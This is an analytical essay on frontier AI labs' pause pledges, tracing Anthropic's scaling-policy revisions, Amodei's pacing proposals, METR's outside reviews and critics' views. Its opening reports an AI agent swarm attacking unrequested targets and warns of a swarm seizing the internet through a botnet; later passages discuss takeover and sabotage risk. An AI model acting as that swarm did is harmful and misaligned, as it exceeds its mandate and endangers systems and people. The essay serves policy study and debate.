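*We Must Pace the Frontier* followed in September, and Amodei gave two reasons for writing it. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at helping to build the next ones. The other was the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and sacrificed themselves for the success of the group. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, similarly misaligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He had earlier asked what to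 do with extra time, and he now answered that if researchers spent an additional year or two on alignment before models reached critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk.

He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier lab gives outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, continuing access to its work much like that of an employee. These embedded evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models.
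2. Labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed only to the embedded evaluators. This was a real concession, since others could trust a pause only if outsiders could see inside the lab. But it did not require the company to train more slowly, and the steps that would limit speed all depended on other people. In November Amodei went a little further and announced short delays that Anthropic would impose on itself, along with an outline of legislation.

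The other labs' support in September made an industry agreement look more likely, but that support was far from universal. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, notes that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had dissented two days before the essay appeared, and that neither the US nor the Chinese government took up the call that weekend. Amodei wrote in November that the White House had since advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry and had set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

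Amodei no longer objects that extra time wouldn't be useful, but his view on whether one lab should try to create it alone has hardly changed. His case against one lab pausing alone therefore rests much more on coordination than it did in 2023.

### Whether his statements fit together

In November Amodei said that pausing AI development was infeasible and undesirable, that developers must still slow down, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely. The first two claims are consistent, because a developer can want to slow down without wanting to stop, and he says clearly that pacing means slowing down. The other pairs of claims are harder to reconcile.

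The coordination defence holds that a lone halt is futile because others will carry on. This does not explain why Anthropic would stop if it decided that AI could not be built safely, since others would carry on just as eagerly then. Amodei may think a company should refuse to take part in a catastrophe even if its refusal changes nothing. That would be an honourable reason, but it would mean that futility is not a sufficient excuse for continuing, as critics have said all along.

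The defence assumes that it matters whether the leader is careful. If nobody can build AI safely, a careful lab's models are about as dangerous as a careless lab's, so there is little point in holding on to the lead. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei has to believe that good operations and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz thinks that belief is wrong, and that even the best practices Anthropic encourages are woefully inadequate. But if Amodei sincerely believes it, it makes sense for him to keep building now and to stop if he ever changes his mind.

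On this reading, Amodei is consistent, but his assurance is almost irrelevant to the dispute. Anthropic would stop if it concluded that AI cannot be built safely at all. The old pledge covered the much more ordinary situation where a lab thinks safe AI is possible but its latest model is too capable for its current safeguards. A lab in that situation could continue without contradicting anything Amodei said in November.

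Amodei's remark that pausing is undesirable is also hard to reconcile with what Favaro and Clark wrote in June. They thought it would be good for the world to have the option of a temporary pause, and expected Anthropic to join one. Amodei did not limit his remark to lone pauses. His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it can be built safely. The worry about authoritarian states would largely disappear in a verified pause that included them, and a temporary pause would only postpone the benefits. He probably meant that pausing is undesirable as things stand, without verification. But he wrote that he "continued" to think so, as if it were a settled view, and a rival deciding whether to trust the June offer would have good reason to ask him whether he meant verified pauses too.

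Claims that a pause is infeasible also deserve some suspicion. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, treats feasibility as one of the hard questions about restraint, but argues that political will may change dramatically as AI transforms the world and that effort on the necessary scale has many precedents. As a small example of such change, Amodei saw a path to slight moderation in January, and by September of the same year the heads of his main competitors were endorsing a slowdown within hours of his proposing one.

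The timing is the most uncomfortable part of his position. Counting from September 2026, his forecast of a swarm that could take over the internet falls between March and September 2027. He believes a slowdown could prevent such things, but most of the slowdown he wants depends on other labs and governments agreeing to it. If they haven't agreed by then, and Anthropic has a model it can't adequately safeguard, nothing he has promised would require the company to stop.

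## Positions that reject the choice between the two

Some people reject both the critics' demand that a lab promise to stop on its own and the labs' offer to stop only if the others do too. Some would let a lab continue as long as it admitted the danger, others would leave the pace of AI to the law, and others doubt that halting would help at all.

### Carrying on, but saying that it isn't safe

The idea of an escape clause with duties attached comes from METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which the evaluator published under its earlier name, ARC Evals, a week after Anthropic issued its first policy. METR wanted developers to name the abilities that would make further scaling unsafe, and to be ready to pause if their protections fell behind. But it worried that only the cautious developers would slow down. It therefore suggested that a developer might sometimes keep scaling,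 on these conditions:

1. It believes that the risk from other developers' scaling is unacceptably high, and it has exhausted other ways of preventing that risk, including intensive advocacy for regulation.
2. It keeps working with governments on immediate limits that would bind every developer, itself included.
3. It tells its employees, its board and state authorities that it is invoking the clause and that its scaling is no longer safe.
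4. It says clearly that the catastrophic risk is immediate and comes partly from its own systems, and it accepts accountability for going ahead.

This proposal is attractive because it never forces a lab into a halt it considers useless, yet makes carrying on very uncomfortable. Few chief executives would want to tell a regulator that their product might cause a catastrophe and that they were still building it. Employees could resign over such a statement, and legislators could act on it.

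According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research centre GovAI, Anthropic's 2023 policy let the company loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. A looser exception, in a footnote to the policy's second version, applied whenever another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The think tank IAPS had complained that the early policy mentioned contact with governments only in the emergency case, and IAPS's *Responsible Scaling* urged companies to specify when they would alert the authorities.

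Karnofsky says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that METR's wording was based on overestimates of how much tests would reveal about risk and how willing policymakers would be to assume that AI is dangerous until someone proves it safe. METR wrote as if a lab would know when its scaling had stopped being safe. Anthropic found that it could show neither that a model was safe nor that it was dangerous when it came to biological weapons, and a lab in that position can't honestly make the statement METR wanted. Karnofsky would now tone down the words "unacceptably high" and "immediate". He expects invoking the clause would alarm nobody and would teach other developers that they can scrap a commitment once it becomes inconvenient.

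This is a good objection to METR's wording but a weaker one to the duty itself. A lab could give notice as soon as it can no longer show that a model is safe, which depends on its own evidence rather than a forecast of catastrophe. Anthropic did roughly this when it switched on stronger safeguards in May 2025. But such notices might become so routine that people stop reading them.

Anthropic's current policy keeps part of the duty. The company must publish a Risk Report every three to six months and let staff with regular clearance read it unredacted. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly on the grounds that it adds little to the risk rivals are already creating, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report. Williams and Freund welcome the reports, but they doubt that a report justifying release despite unacceptable risk would draw as much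 attention as a pause. They add that Anthropic will mostly be assessing itself, since the policy requires outside review only in narrow circumstances.

There has been some outside checking. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report on automating AI research, then published an updated review and said it expected the public report to change accordingly. METR had said in 2023 that outsiders should be able to verify and criticise how a lab carries out its policy, although the escape clause relied on the lab's own account.

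A duty of notice would answer the complaint about broken promises fairly well, because a lab that openly says it is going ahead with something unsafe hasn't misled anyone. It would do much less about racing, because the lab keeps training unless other people's reactions to the news lead it to stop. Someone who holds this view would think less of a lab for going ahead quietly, but not for refusing the unconditional pledge.

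### Leaving the pace to public law

A lab that promises to stop or to confess still decides for itself whether to continue. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues that the decision should not rest with the company. Karpf, who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, thinks that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But he also thinks that Amodei puts commercial ambition ahead of his worries, since they did not make him delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. Karpf expects commercial pressure to distort good intentions in predictable ways. He says that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revise them whenever they get in its way.

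Karpf's best example is the plan for embedded evaluators, which Amodei compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors only because the government requires them to and can impose heavy fines. He asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000, so an evaluator earning a fifth of that, with the same skills and a desk in the same office, would eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would come from funders deeply invested in Anthropic. Karpf thinks the likelier precedent is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse.

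He would rather see government use the powers it has. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could enforce the rules much more aggressively and hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. By then Amodei had called for government to be able to block dangerous models. In November he proposed a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help improve the next one, much longer than the 14 days Anthropic imposes on itself, as Parekh (2026) notes. But such a law would also slow Anthropic's rivals, so Karpf could still say that it suits the company.

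Some of the people he might expect to oppose him agree with him on the central point. METR said in 2023 that voluntary commitments would be insufficient and that it didn't intend them as a substitute for regulation. Karnofsky accepts the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies" as true, although one commenter regretted that it appeared only two-thirds of the way through a long post.

The main objection is that good law may not arrive in time. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, points out that legislating becomes difficult if passing a bill takes longer than a generation of models. After the February rewrite, Mowshowitz wrote that "this government is not going to help". The White House's later support for outside evaluators makes that look a little too bleak, but a government that helps may do it badly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers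 rules that would tie what a company may do to the risk its systems pose. The group thinks such rules would be ideal if run well, but because judging risk is subjective, a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse or bungle them.

Milton Mueller's Internet Governance Project (IGP) worries about which part of government would be in charge. A June 2026 executive order told federal agencies to develop classified tests for the most capable models, and invited developers to give the government confidential access up to 30 days before sharing such models with other trusted partners. Although the scheme is voluntary, IGP dislikes the idea of security agencies reviewing an information technology before its release. It recalls that the US government classified encryption as a weapon in the 1970s and spent decades trying to keep strong versions from civilians.

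If Karpf is right, the pledge is a poor test of a lab, because a company that made it would still decide for itself when to stop. A better test would be what the lab lobbies for and whether it accepts laws it did not write. But that test gives a lab little guidance on what to do before such laws exist. A pledge could provide some guidance until then, and it wouldn't prevent anyone from legislating.

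### Pause talk as marketing

More suspicious critics think labs talk about pausing out of financial self-interest. The blogger Reece (2026), in *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, calls a pause "pretty convenient" for a company with billions of dollars coming in, since the revenue would continue while the competition stood still. He also recalls that the same people worried in 2019 about GPT-2, a language model that now seems quaint, though he allows that they may be right this time. Sacks goes further and accuses the labs of regulatory capture, meaning that they want rules that burden everyone else.

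Some people oppose a pause because they think it is bad policy. In April 2023 the AI scientists Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng held an event against the proposed six-month halt. According to *On Pausing AI* (2023), they argued that a pause, and especially a government ban, would be misguided innovation policy, and that governments should address specific risks from particular applications. This argument doesn't depend on anyone's motives. But people who see little danger will naturally look for a commercial explanation when a company says it is frightened.

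Reece's point works only against a shared pause. If Anthropic stopped alone, its rivals would release better models and its customers would start to leave. A lab with commercial motives for talking about a pause would therefore offer a shared pause and refuse the unconditional pledge, which is what Anthropic has done. But a sincere lab that believed the coordination defence would do the same, which weakens the critics' case.

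Other evidence doesn't settle the question of Anthropic's motives either. Employees of competing labs signed the July statement on pacing, which is hard to explain as one company's marketing, though it could still reflect the interests of the leading labs as a group. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news of its self-imposed delays, so investors evidently didn't see them as much of a sacrifice. The larger problem with treating the warnings as marketing is that a company can profit from a true warning, so knowing why Anthropic wants a pause wouldn't tell anyone whether a pause would reduce the danger.

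IGP's stronger argument would hold even if every lab were sincere. A moratorium would need every government and every firm in the computer industry to comply. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and the European Union are unlikely to trust one another enough to stop, or to open their most advanced systems to foreign inspectors. Even if inspectors caught a powerful state cheating, nobody could make it comply, and an effective moratorium would require worldwide surveillance of computing. Anthropic has offered to research ways of verifying a pause. IGP answers from its experience promoting a neutral body to attribute cyberattacks, where the hard part was getting rival states to commit to it rather than knowing what to build.

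This is a bigger problem for the labs than for the critics who want a pledge, because one company can stop its own training without a treaty, inspections or trust from others. But IGP also rejects the claim that self-improving software will lead to an all-powerful system, so it sees little reason for a lab to promise either kind of pause.

### Pausing and pacing

Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, takes the dangers more seriously than IGP does, but in November 2026 he called it a "blunder" to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. *Press Play To Continue*, which he published in March, argues that AI development is going better than anyone had a right to expect. In his view, progress has to wait for better chips, several private companies lead instead of one monopolist or a state, democracies control most of the supply chain, and a halt would put all of this at risk. An earlier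 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, argues that a pause might also make later progress more sudden, leaving less time to see what the systems were doing and correct it.

Leicht especially fears a pause in the United States alone. He expects that the chips, money and talent would move to another country, perhaps an undemocratic one. A treaty could prevent this, but he thinks politicians would pass a domestic pause before an election and leave the treaty for later.

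*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses*, a reply on LessWrong, says that Leicht treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. This criticism is fair, because pause advocates want to use the time to improve the odds. A commenter notes that Senator Sanders's moratorium bill would ban exports of advanced chips to countries without comparable protections. Leicht had already considered the export ban, and objects that it does nothing about chips already abroad or supply chains that move.

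He prefers pacing, and describes three ways of doing it:

- Input limits restrict the resources, such as computing power, that go into developing AI.
- Safety gates require a developer to meet a safety standard before going further.
- Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time.

Leicht would combine the methods in sequence, though he admits that practical constraints make most of them almost unworkable today. Pacing might also slow AI development less than the word suggests. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, who signed the July statement, as wanting a temporary slowdown to a rate "still much faster than even today’s".

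The main objection is that this would not be enough. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that labs disclose how they use their computing power, that auditors check the figures, and that labs move most of the computing power used to make models more capable towards customers and safety research. They estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at a runaway pace, by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent an AI takeover. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends what Leicht calls a blunder. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that America was serious, and resume slowly only if China refused a deal.

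Pacing and pausing are also harder to separate than Leicht's terms suggest. A lab that can't pass a safety gate has to stop until it can. Anthropic committed to this in its old pledge, and a legal gate would require it of every lab.

Most of Leicht's case against pausing concerns whole countries. If one lab halted, other private companies would still lead, the industry would not move abroad, and rivals would soon use any idle chips. His argument therefore gives a lab less reason to refuse the pledge than it first appears to. The lab would still risk resuming from a worse position, so he would probably not criticize it for refusing. But he also observes that saying you want to pace the frontier is very easy, while defending any of the flawed mechanisms for doing so is much harder. By that standard, a lab that refuses the pledge should at least say which mechanism it would accept. It also could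 not justify its refusal simply by pointing to China, because Leicht thinks America's lead is now large enough for Congress or the White House to slow the labs without a deal.

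## What the written stopping conditions said and how they changed

If a company exists to build AI safely, it should be possible to say what would show that it had failed. But if a lab doesn't say what findings would make it stop, it can respond to any bad news by saying that frontier AI still needs careful builders.

The philosopher Karl Popper called a theory falsifiable if it ruled out something that people could in principle observe. A lab's mission can meet a similar standard if the lab names in advance a finding that outsiders can check and that would oblige it to change course. If the lab chooses the finding afterwards, it can choose one it hasn't made. If outsiders can't check the finding, the public has to take the lab's word. If the finding doesn't oblige the lab to change course, the lab can report it and carry on as before.

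Many worthwhile missions fail this standard. Nobody expects a hospital to say what discovery would make it give up medicine. But a hospital doesn't warn that its own work might cause a global catastrophe, or ask for trust because it is more careful than its competitors. The change of course also doesn't have to be a halt, since a lab could promise to hand the decision to a regulator. Anthropic chose a halt, so this section starts with its policy.

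### An unconditional pledge that lasted thirteen months

Anthropic built its 2023 policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable. It committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to specify them once it understood such models better. The policy was therefore most precise about models that were unlikely to justify a long halt. Anthropic partly made up for this by promising to define the tests for each level by the time it developed models at the level below.

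Outsiders could check very little of this themselves. The public learned of several lapses only because Anthropic chose to report them in an October 2024 review of its first year under the policy. It had finished one round of tests three days late. Some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. In one area, the tests weren't designed to establish the policy's safety margin, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale. Anthropic judged that none of this had created more than minimal risk.

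A footnote in the second version of the policy, issued the same month, contained the escape clause about less careful rivals. The company's list of the most notable changes, reprinted in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), has eleven items and doesn't mention the footnote. The list describes the update as "maintaining our commitment" not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

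Karnofsky writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic always had language saying it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adhere to similar ones. This is accurate for the second version but overstates what the first one said. The first version, from 2023, made an exception for an extreme emergency, and an ordinary competitor a few months behind would hardly have qualified.

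The pledge was thus close to unconditional from September 2023 until October 2024, and had an escape clause for the sixteen months after that. Critics who say that Anthropic abandoned an unconditional pledge in February 2026 are describing a text that it had already replaced. But the clause already let Anthropic out of the pledge if a reckless rival overtook it, so its competitors' behaviour doesn't fully explain why it needed to rewrite the policy before using the clause.

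Two smaller revisions followed in 2025. In March Anthropic withdrew its promise to define each level's tests in advance, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't come in neat levels. In May it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard. The standard had covered all insiders except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state, but it no longer required protection against any sophisticated insider. Anthropic reasoned that the relevant danger came from many people getting access to an unguarded model, and that few employees could steal one.

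Later that month Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards, including classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. This is the clearest case of the policy's conditions working as intended. Anthropic acted before it was sure the safeguards were required, and it did not have to pause because they were ready. The insider change looks reasonable in itself, but Anthropic made it only days before it had to meet the standard.

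### Three reasons for the rewrite

In February 2026 Anthropic explained the rewrite by pointing to ambiguous tests, slow governments and safeguards that no company could achieve by itself.

It called the problem with testing a "zone of ambiguity" and gave the same example Karnofsky does, uncertainty about biological weapons. Quick tests couldn't resolve that uncertainty, and the laboratory studies that might have resolved it took so long that more powerful models were available before they finished.

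Outside evaluators have run into this ambiguity too. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that much of the evidence on how much AI was speeding up the company's research had several plausible interpretations. But uncertainty about whether a model has crossed a threshold is mainly a reason to decide beforehand how to treat unclear cases. Anthropic had settled that question in 2025 by erring on the side of caution, and it could have applied the same rule to a pause. The ambiguity does weaken the hope that crossing a threshold would persuade anyone else to act.

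Anthropic says it knew in 2023 that some later safeguards would probably be beyond any one company. It had hoped that by then the world would see the dangers and governments would help. Instead, it says, policy shifted towards competitiveness and growth. That description was fair in February 2026 but less so in the autumn, when the White House began to support outside evaluators.

The third reason matters most because it made the pledge look to Karnofsky like a promise of a very long halt. Anthropic could have avoided this by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it was sure to comply, and it deserves some credit for refusing. Still, a pledge to pause when safeguards fall behind is meant for exactly that situation. If Anthropic expected to end up there, it had learned that the pledge would be hard to keep, which doesn't show that the pledge was wrong.

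Anthropic also acted early, to prepare for a problem it thought likely. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) warns about one developer pausing alone, then adds that "this situation has not yet arisen".

### Whether a costly trigger distorts the test

The pressure Karnofsky describes on staff to find models below the thresholds could sway their decisions even if nobody lies. Suppose a team must decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, the evidence is mixed, and a "yes" might cost the company billions. The team can ask for one more test or decide that the threshold needs a clearer definition. Each step may be defensible, but together they would make a "no" more likely. A vaguer test leaves more room for this, so the zone of ambiguity makes the problem worse.

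Anthropic's records partly support this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its policy's threshold for models able to automate entry-level AI research, but that ruling this out was getting harder and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway, as it had promised to do for its more capable models. Two weeks later it replaced the policy. In November it announced that it had met a threshold for AI speeding up AI research, but by then its rules no longer tied a halt to such a finding.

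This roughly fits Karnofsky's argument, since the company became readier to say "yes" once that answer required little of it. But the models had improved a lot in nine months, and the two thresholds were different. The November finding also appeared in a share prospectus, where a company can be sued for hiding risks from investors. The episode is therefore only weak evidence for his argument. The activation of ASL-3 fits a little better, because Anthropic took the cautious option when it was unsure and the safeguards cost, in its words, a reasonable amount.

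The pressure Karnofsky describes, even if real, doesn't by itself justify removing a lab's stopping condition. A drug company with a lot of money at stake in a trial has the same motive to overlook harm, and the usual remedy is to agree on stopping rules beforehand and have an independent committee review the data. A lab could similarly let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed its threshold. Karnofsky could still object that a lone halt would be politically useless. He may be right, but that objection doesn't depend on the testers being biased.

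### Conditions that moved as they came near

Critics say that Anthropic dropped its conditions as it approached them, and the dates mostly support this. Two months before it first needed the next level's safeguards, Anthropic withdrew its promise to define tests in advance. It narrowed the security standard in the month it had to comply, and removed the commitment to pause just after admitting that it could barely rule out having reached a threshold.

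The revisions continued after February. The threshold for automated research is the best example, because Anthropic has now worded it three ways:

- In February 2026 it was a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.
- In April Anthropic specified that it meant the pace at which AI capabilities improve, not the productivity of researchers. It also added a separate clarification that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.
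- In July it required the pace to be double both what it would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest sustained pace it had seen without that help. A model able to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

Doubling the pace of progress is more demanding than it sounds. If computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined improvement is ninefold. Doubling that pace means fitting two such years into one, which makes the improvement 81-fold.

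The July wording also settled a case that had come up in discussion, in which progress would have slowed for other reasons, such as a chip shortage, but AI assistance keeps it steady. Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, even though AI would be making progress much faster than it would otherwise be. It wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement, and a steady pace may never accelerate. This is a sensible reading of the threshold's purpose, but it also made the threshold harder to reach.

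The new wording of the threshold took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed it by 15 July. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated from the company's private figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's findings and Anthropic's policy that the threshold had been crossed by early November. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

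A company learns most about a test when it has to apply it, so revising a rule near a threshold doesn't prove bad faith. Honest learning should sometimes make a rule stricter, so the direction of the changes is one way to tell learning from evasion. Some of Anthropic's changes were stricter. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and in July it required itself to disclose each redaction in its public reports. Its May revision of the threshold for novel biological weapons was stricter in one way and looser in another. The threshold now covers weapons about as destructive as COVID-19, where the old wording required something far worse, but a model now meets it only if it can stand in for expertise that perhaps only hundreds of people have.

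On balance, Anthropic has become stricter about what it discloses and looser about what would make it stop. This supports the critics' description of what happened. It supports their explanation less, because by July reaching the threshold no longer required a halt, so Anthropic had less to gain from avoiding it.

### What an outsider can check now

The current policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic thinks that once AI dramatically accelerates AI research, a developer should be able to make a strong case that its models won't make catastrophe significantly more likely, even if a leading state steals them or a malicious insider misuses them. It also thinks the safeguards should bind everyone, including the chief executive. But Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following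 them unilaterally", so an outsider who showed that the company fell short of them would not have shown that it broke a promise.

The company's own goals are easier to test. In February, Anthropic set a goal, archived in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, of building an internal method by 1 January 2027 for finding jailbreaks of its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The method had to find them at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws. Anthropic had only "moderate confidence" of succeeding. On 19 October, it announced that it had completed the goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

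That goal had a deadline and a standard of comparison, and Anthropic could have missed it publicly. But Anthropic graded itself, and these goals are not hard commitments, so a miss would have obliged it to do little more than acknowledge the miss. Another goal is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company plans to produce a policy framework on the pace of AI development by that date.

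Risk Reports give critics more to examine. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight numbered claims, including that the company's models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Researchers can challenge that claim directly, and later evidence could disprove it. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Fewer employees are also guaranteed to see the whole report than before. Since July, Anthropic has had to show the unredacted text to at least 200 of them, while the rest of its regular-clearance staff get a version with minimal redactions.

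The policy requires outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust requests it. Otherwise, review is required only if a report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded crosses the automated-research threshold, and if redactions stop readers from judging the risk for themselves. Anthropic has gone further in practice. It had the right to veto *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR had much deeper access for its November assessment, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it might help other developers advance. METR could still state its main conclusions, and it publicly disagreed with Anthropic about how close the threshold was. Of the measures that replaced the old pledge, outside review comes closest to letting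 outsiders show that Anthropic is wrong.

On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic filed the prospectus amendment, in which it said it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The day before, it had said its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. He also notes that Anthropic didn't specify in the filing which future models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

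The finding Anthropic had named in advance came true, and outsiders had been able to examine some of the evidence. The policy required very little in response, committing the company only to its existing plans for security research, internal monitoring and alignment testing, and to a few measures that depend on what its competitors do. Anthropic said it was "evaluating the implications". It isn't clear that the finding even made outside review mandatory, since the automatic rule applies to a model that crosses the threshold and the company hadn't identified such a model.

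The company can stop anyway. Since April its policy has included a statement that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the written commitments don't cover. On 30 November it announced a delay, which Amodei said he could extend "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). An outsider can't check whether Anthropic is satisfied. News outlets also disagreed about what it was delaying. Johnson described a delay to a release, while ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) described a delay to training.

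Outsiders can therefore show more about Anthropic than they could in 2023, including that it missed a goal or made a false claim about a model. But they can't use this to show that its strategy has failed, because Anthropic hasn't named any result that would require it to abandon the strategy.

### What other labs and governments wrote down

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with another project and start helping it if that project is safety-conscious, shares OpenAI's values and comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. This promise reverses the usual escape clause, under which a rival's progress is a reason to carry on. But OpenAI would have to judge both how close the rival was and whether its values were good enough, and nobody outside could make it reach either conclusion.

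OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the RSP, was more specific. The April 2025 version committed OpenAI to halting further development of a model with "critical" capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. One trigger was AI producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. This is a much faster rate than the doubling in Anthropic's policy, but OpenAI's policy called for a halt at that point.

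A competitor clause in the same document allowed OpenAI to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and conclude that the adjustment wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also had to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. These are good conditions, broadly similar to those METR proposed in 2023, but only the announcement is easy for an outsider to verify.

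Google DeepMind loosened its Frontier Safety Framework before Anthropic loosened its own policy, and attracted much less anger. In the first version, in May 2024, DeepMind wrote that if a model reached a warning threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps to keep the model from becoming dangerous without them. In 2025 DeepMind changed this to say that its response might include a hold, and added that whether it adopted these measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. People probably reacted less strongly mostly because DeepMind had never made its original wording central to its reputation.

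All three companies had meanwhile signed something stricter, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. In them, sixteen companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. The text makes no exception for what competitors do, so it is effectively an unconditional pause pledge, although each company sets its own thresholds and nobody enforces them. Even so, it is hard to reconcile with a policy that lets Anthropic go ahead when the risk from the whole industry's models is high, on the grounds that its own models add relatively little.

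Measure 4.2 of the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is similar but has some legal backing. A company that signs the safety chapter, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did, agrees to proceed with developing, selling or using a model only if it finds the most serious risks acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or soon will be, the company must make them acceptable before proceeding, which may mean withholding or withdrawing the model. Signing is voluntary, but companies use the Code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for such models since August 2026.

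The signatory still writes the criteria for acceptable risk, though it must justify them to the Commission's AI Office, which can question them. The law also less clearly covers models that a company keeps for internal use, where Anthropic expects some of the worst dangers to appear first. Anthropic addresses such legal requirements in separate compliance documents, so someone who read only the RSP could miss that the company has agreed to a stopping condition elsewhere. If Anthropic had a model whose risks it couldn't make acceptable, the RSP might let it proceed and explain why, but the Code would require it to stop until it had fixed the problem.

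## What a pledge, or its refusal, reveals about sincerity

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all signed the Seoul commitments, so the signatures don't help anyone tell them apart. Critics who treat refusing an unconditional pause pledge as an admission of racing assume that the pledge would be more revealing. They think a sincere lab would make it and a racing lab, which mainly wants to win and talks about safety as cover, would not. Economists and political scientists have worked out when that kind of inference holds.

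### When a signal separates the sincere from the rest

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) imagined an employer who can't tell good applicants from mediocre ones before hiring them. A good applicant is worth 2 to the employer and a mediocre one is worth 1. Education makes neither more productive, but y units of it cost a good applicant y/2 and a mediocre one y. Suppose the employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y* units and 1 to everyone else. Mediocre applicants won't get y* units if 2 − y* is less than 1, and good ones will if 2 − y*/2 is more than 1. Both conditions hold when y* is between 1 and 2, and the employer can then infer ability from education.

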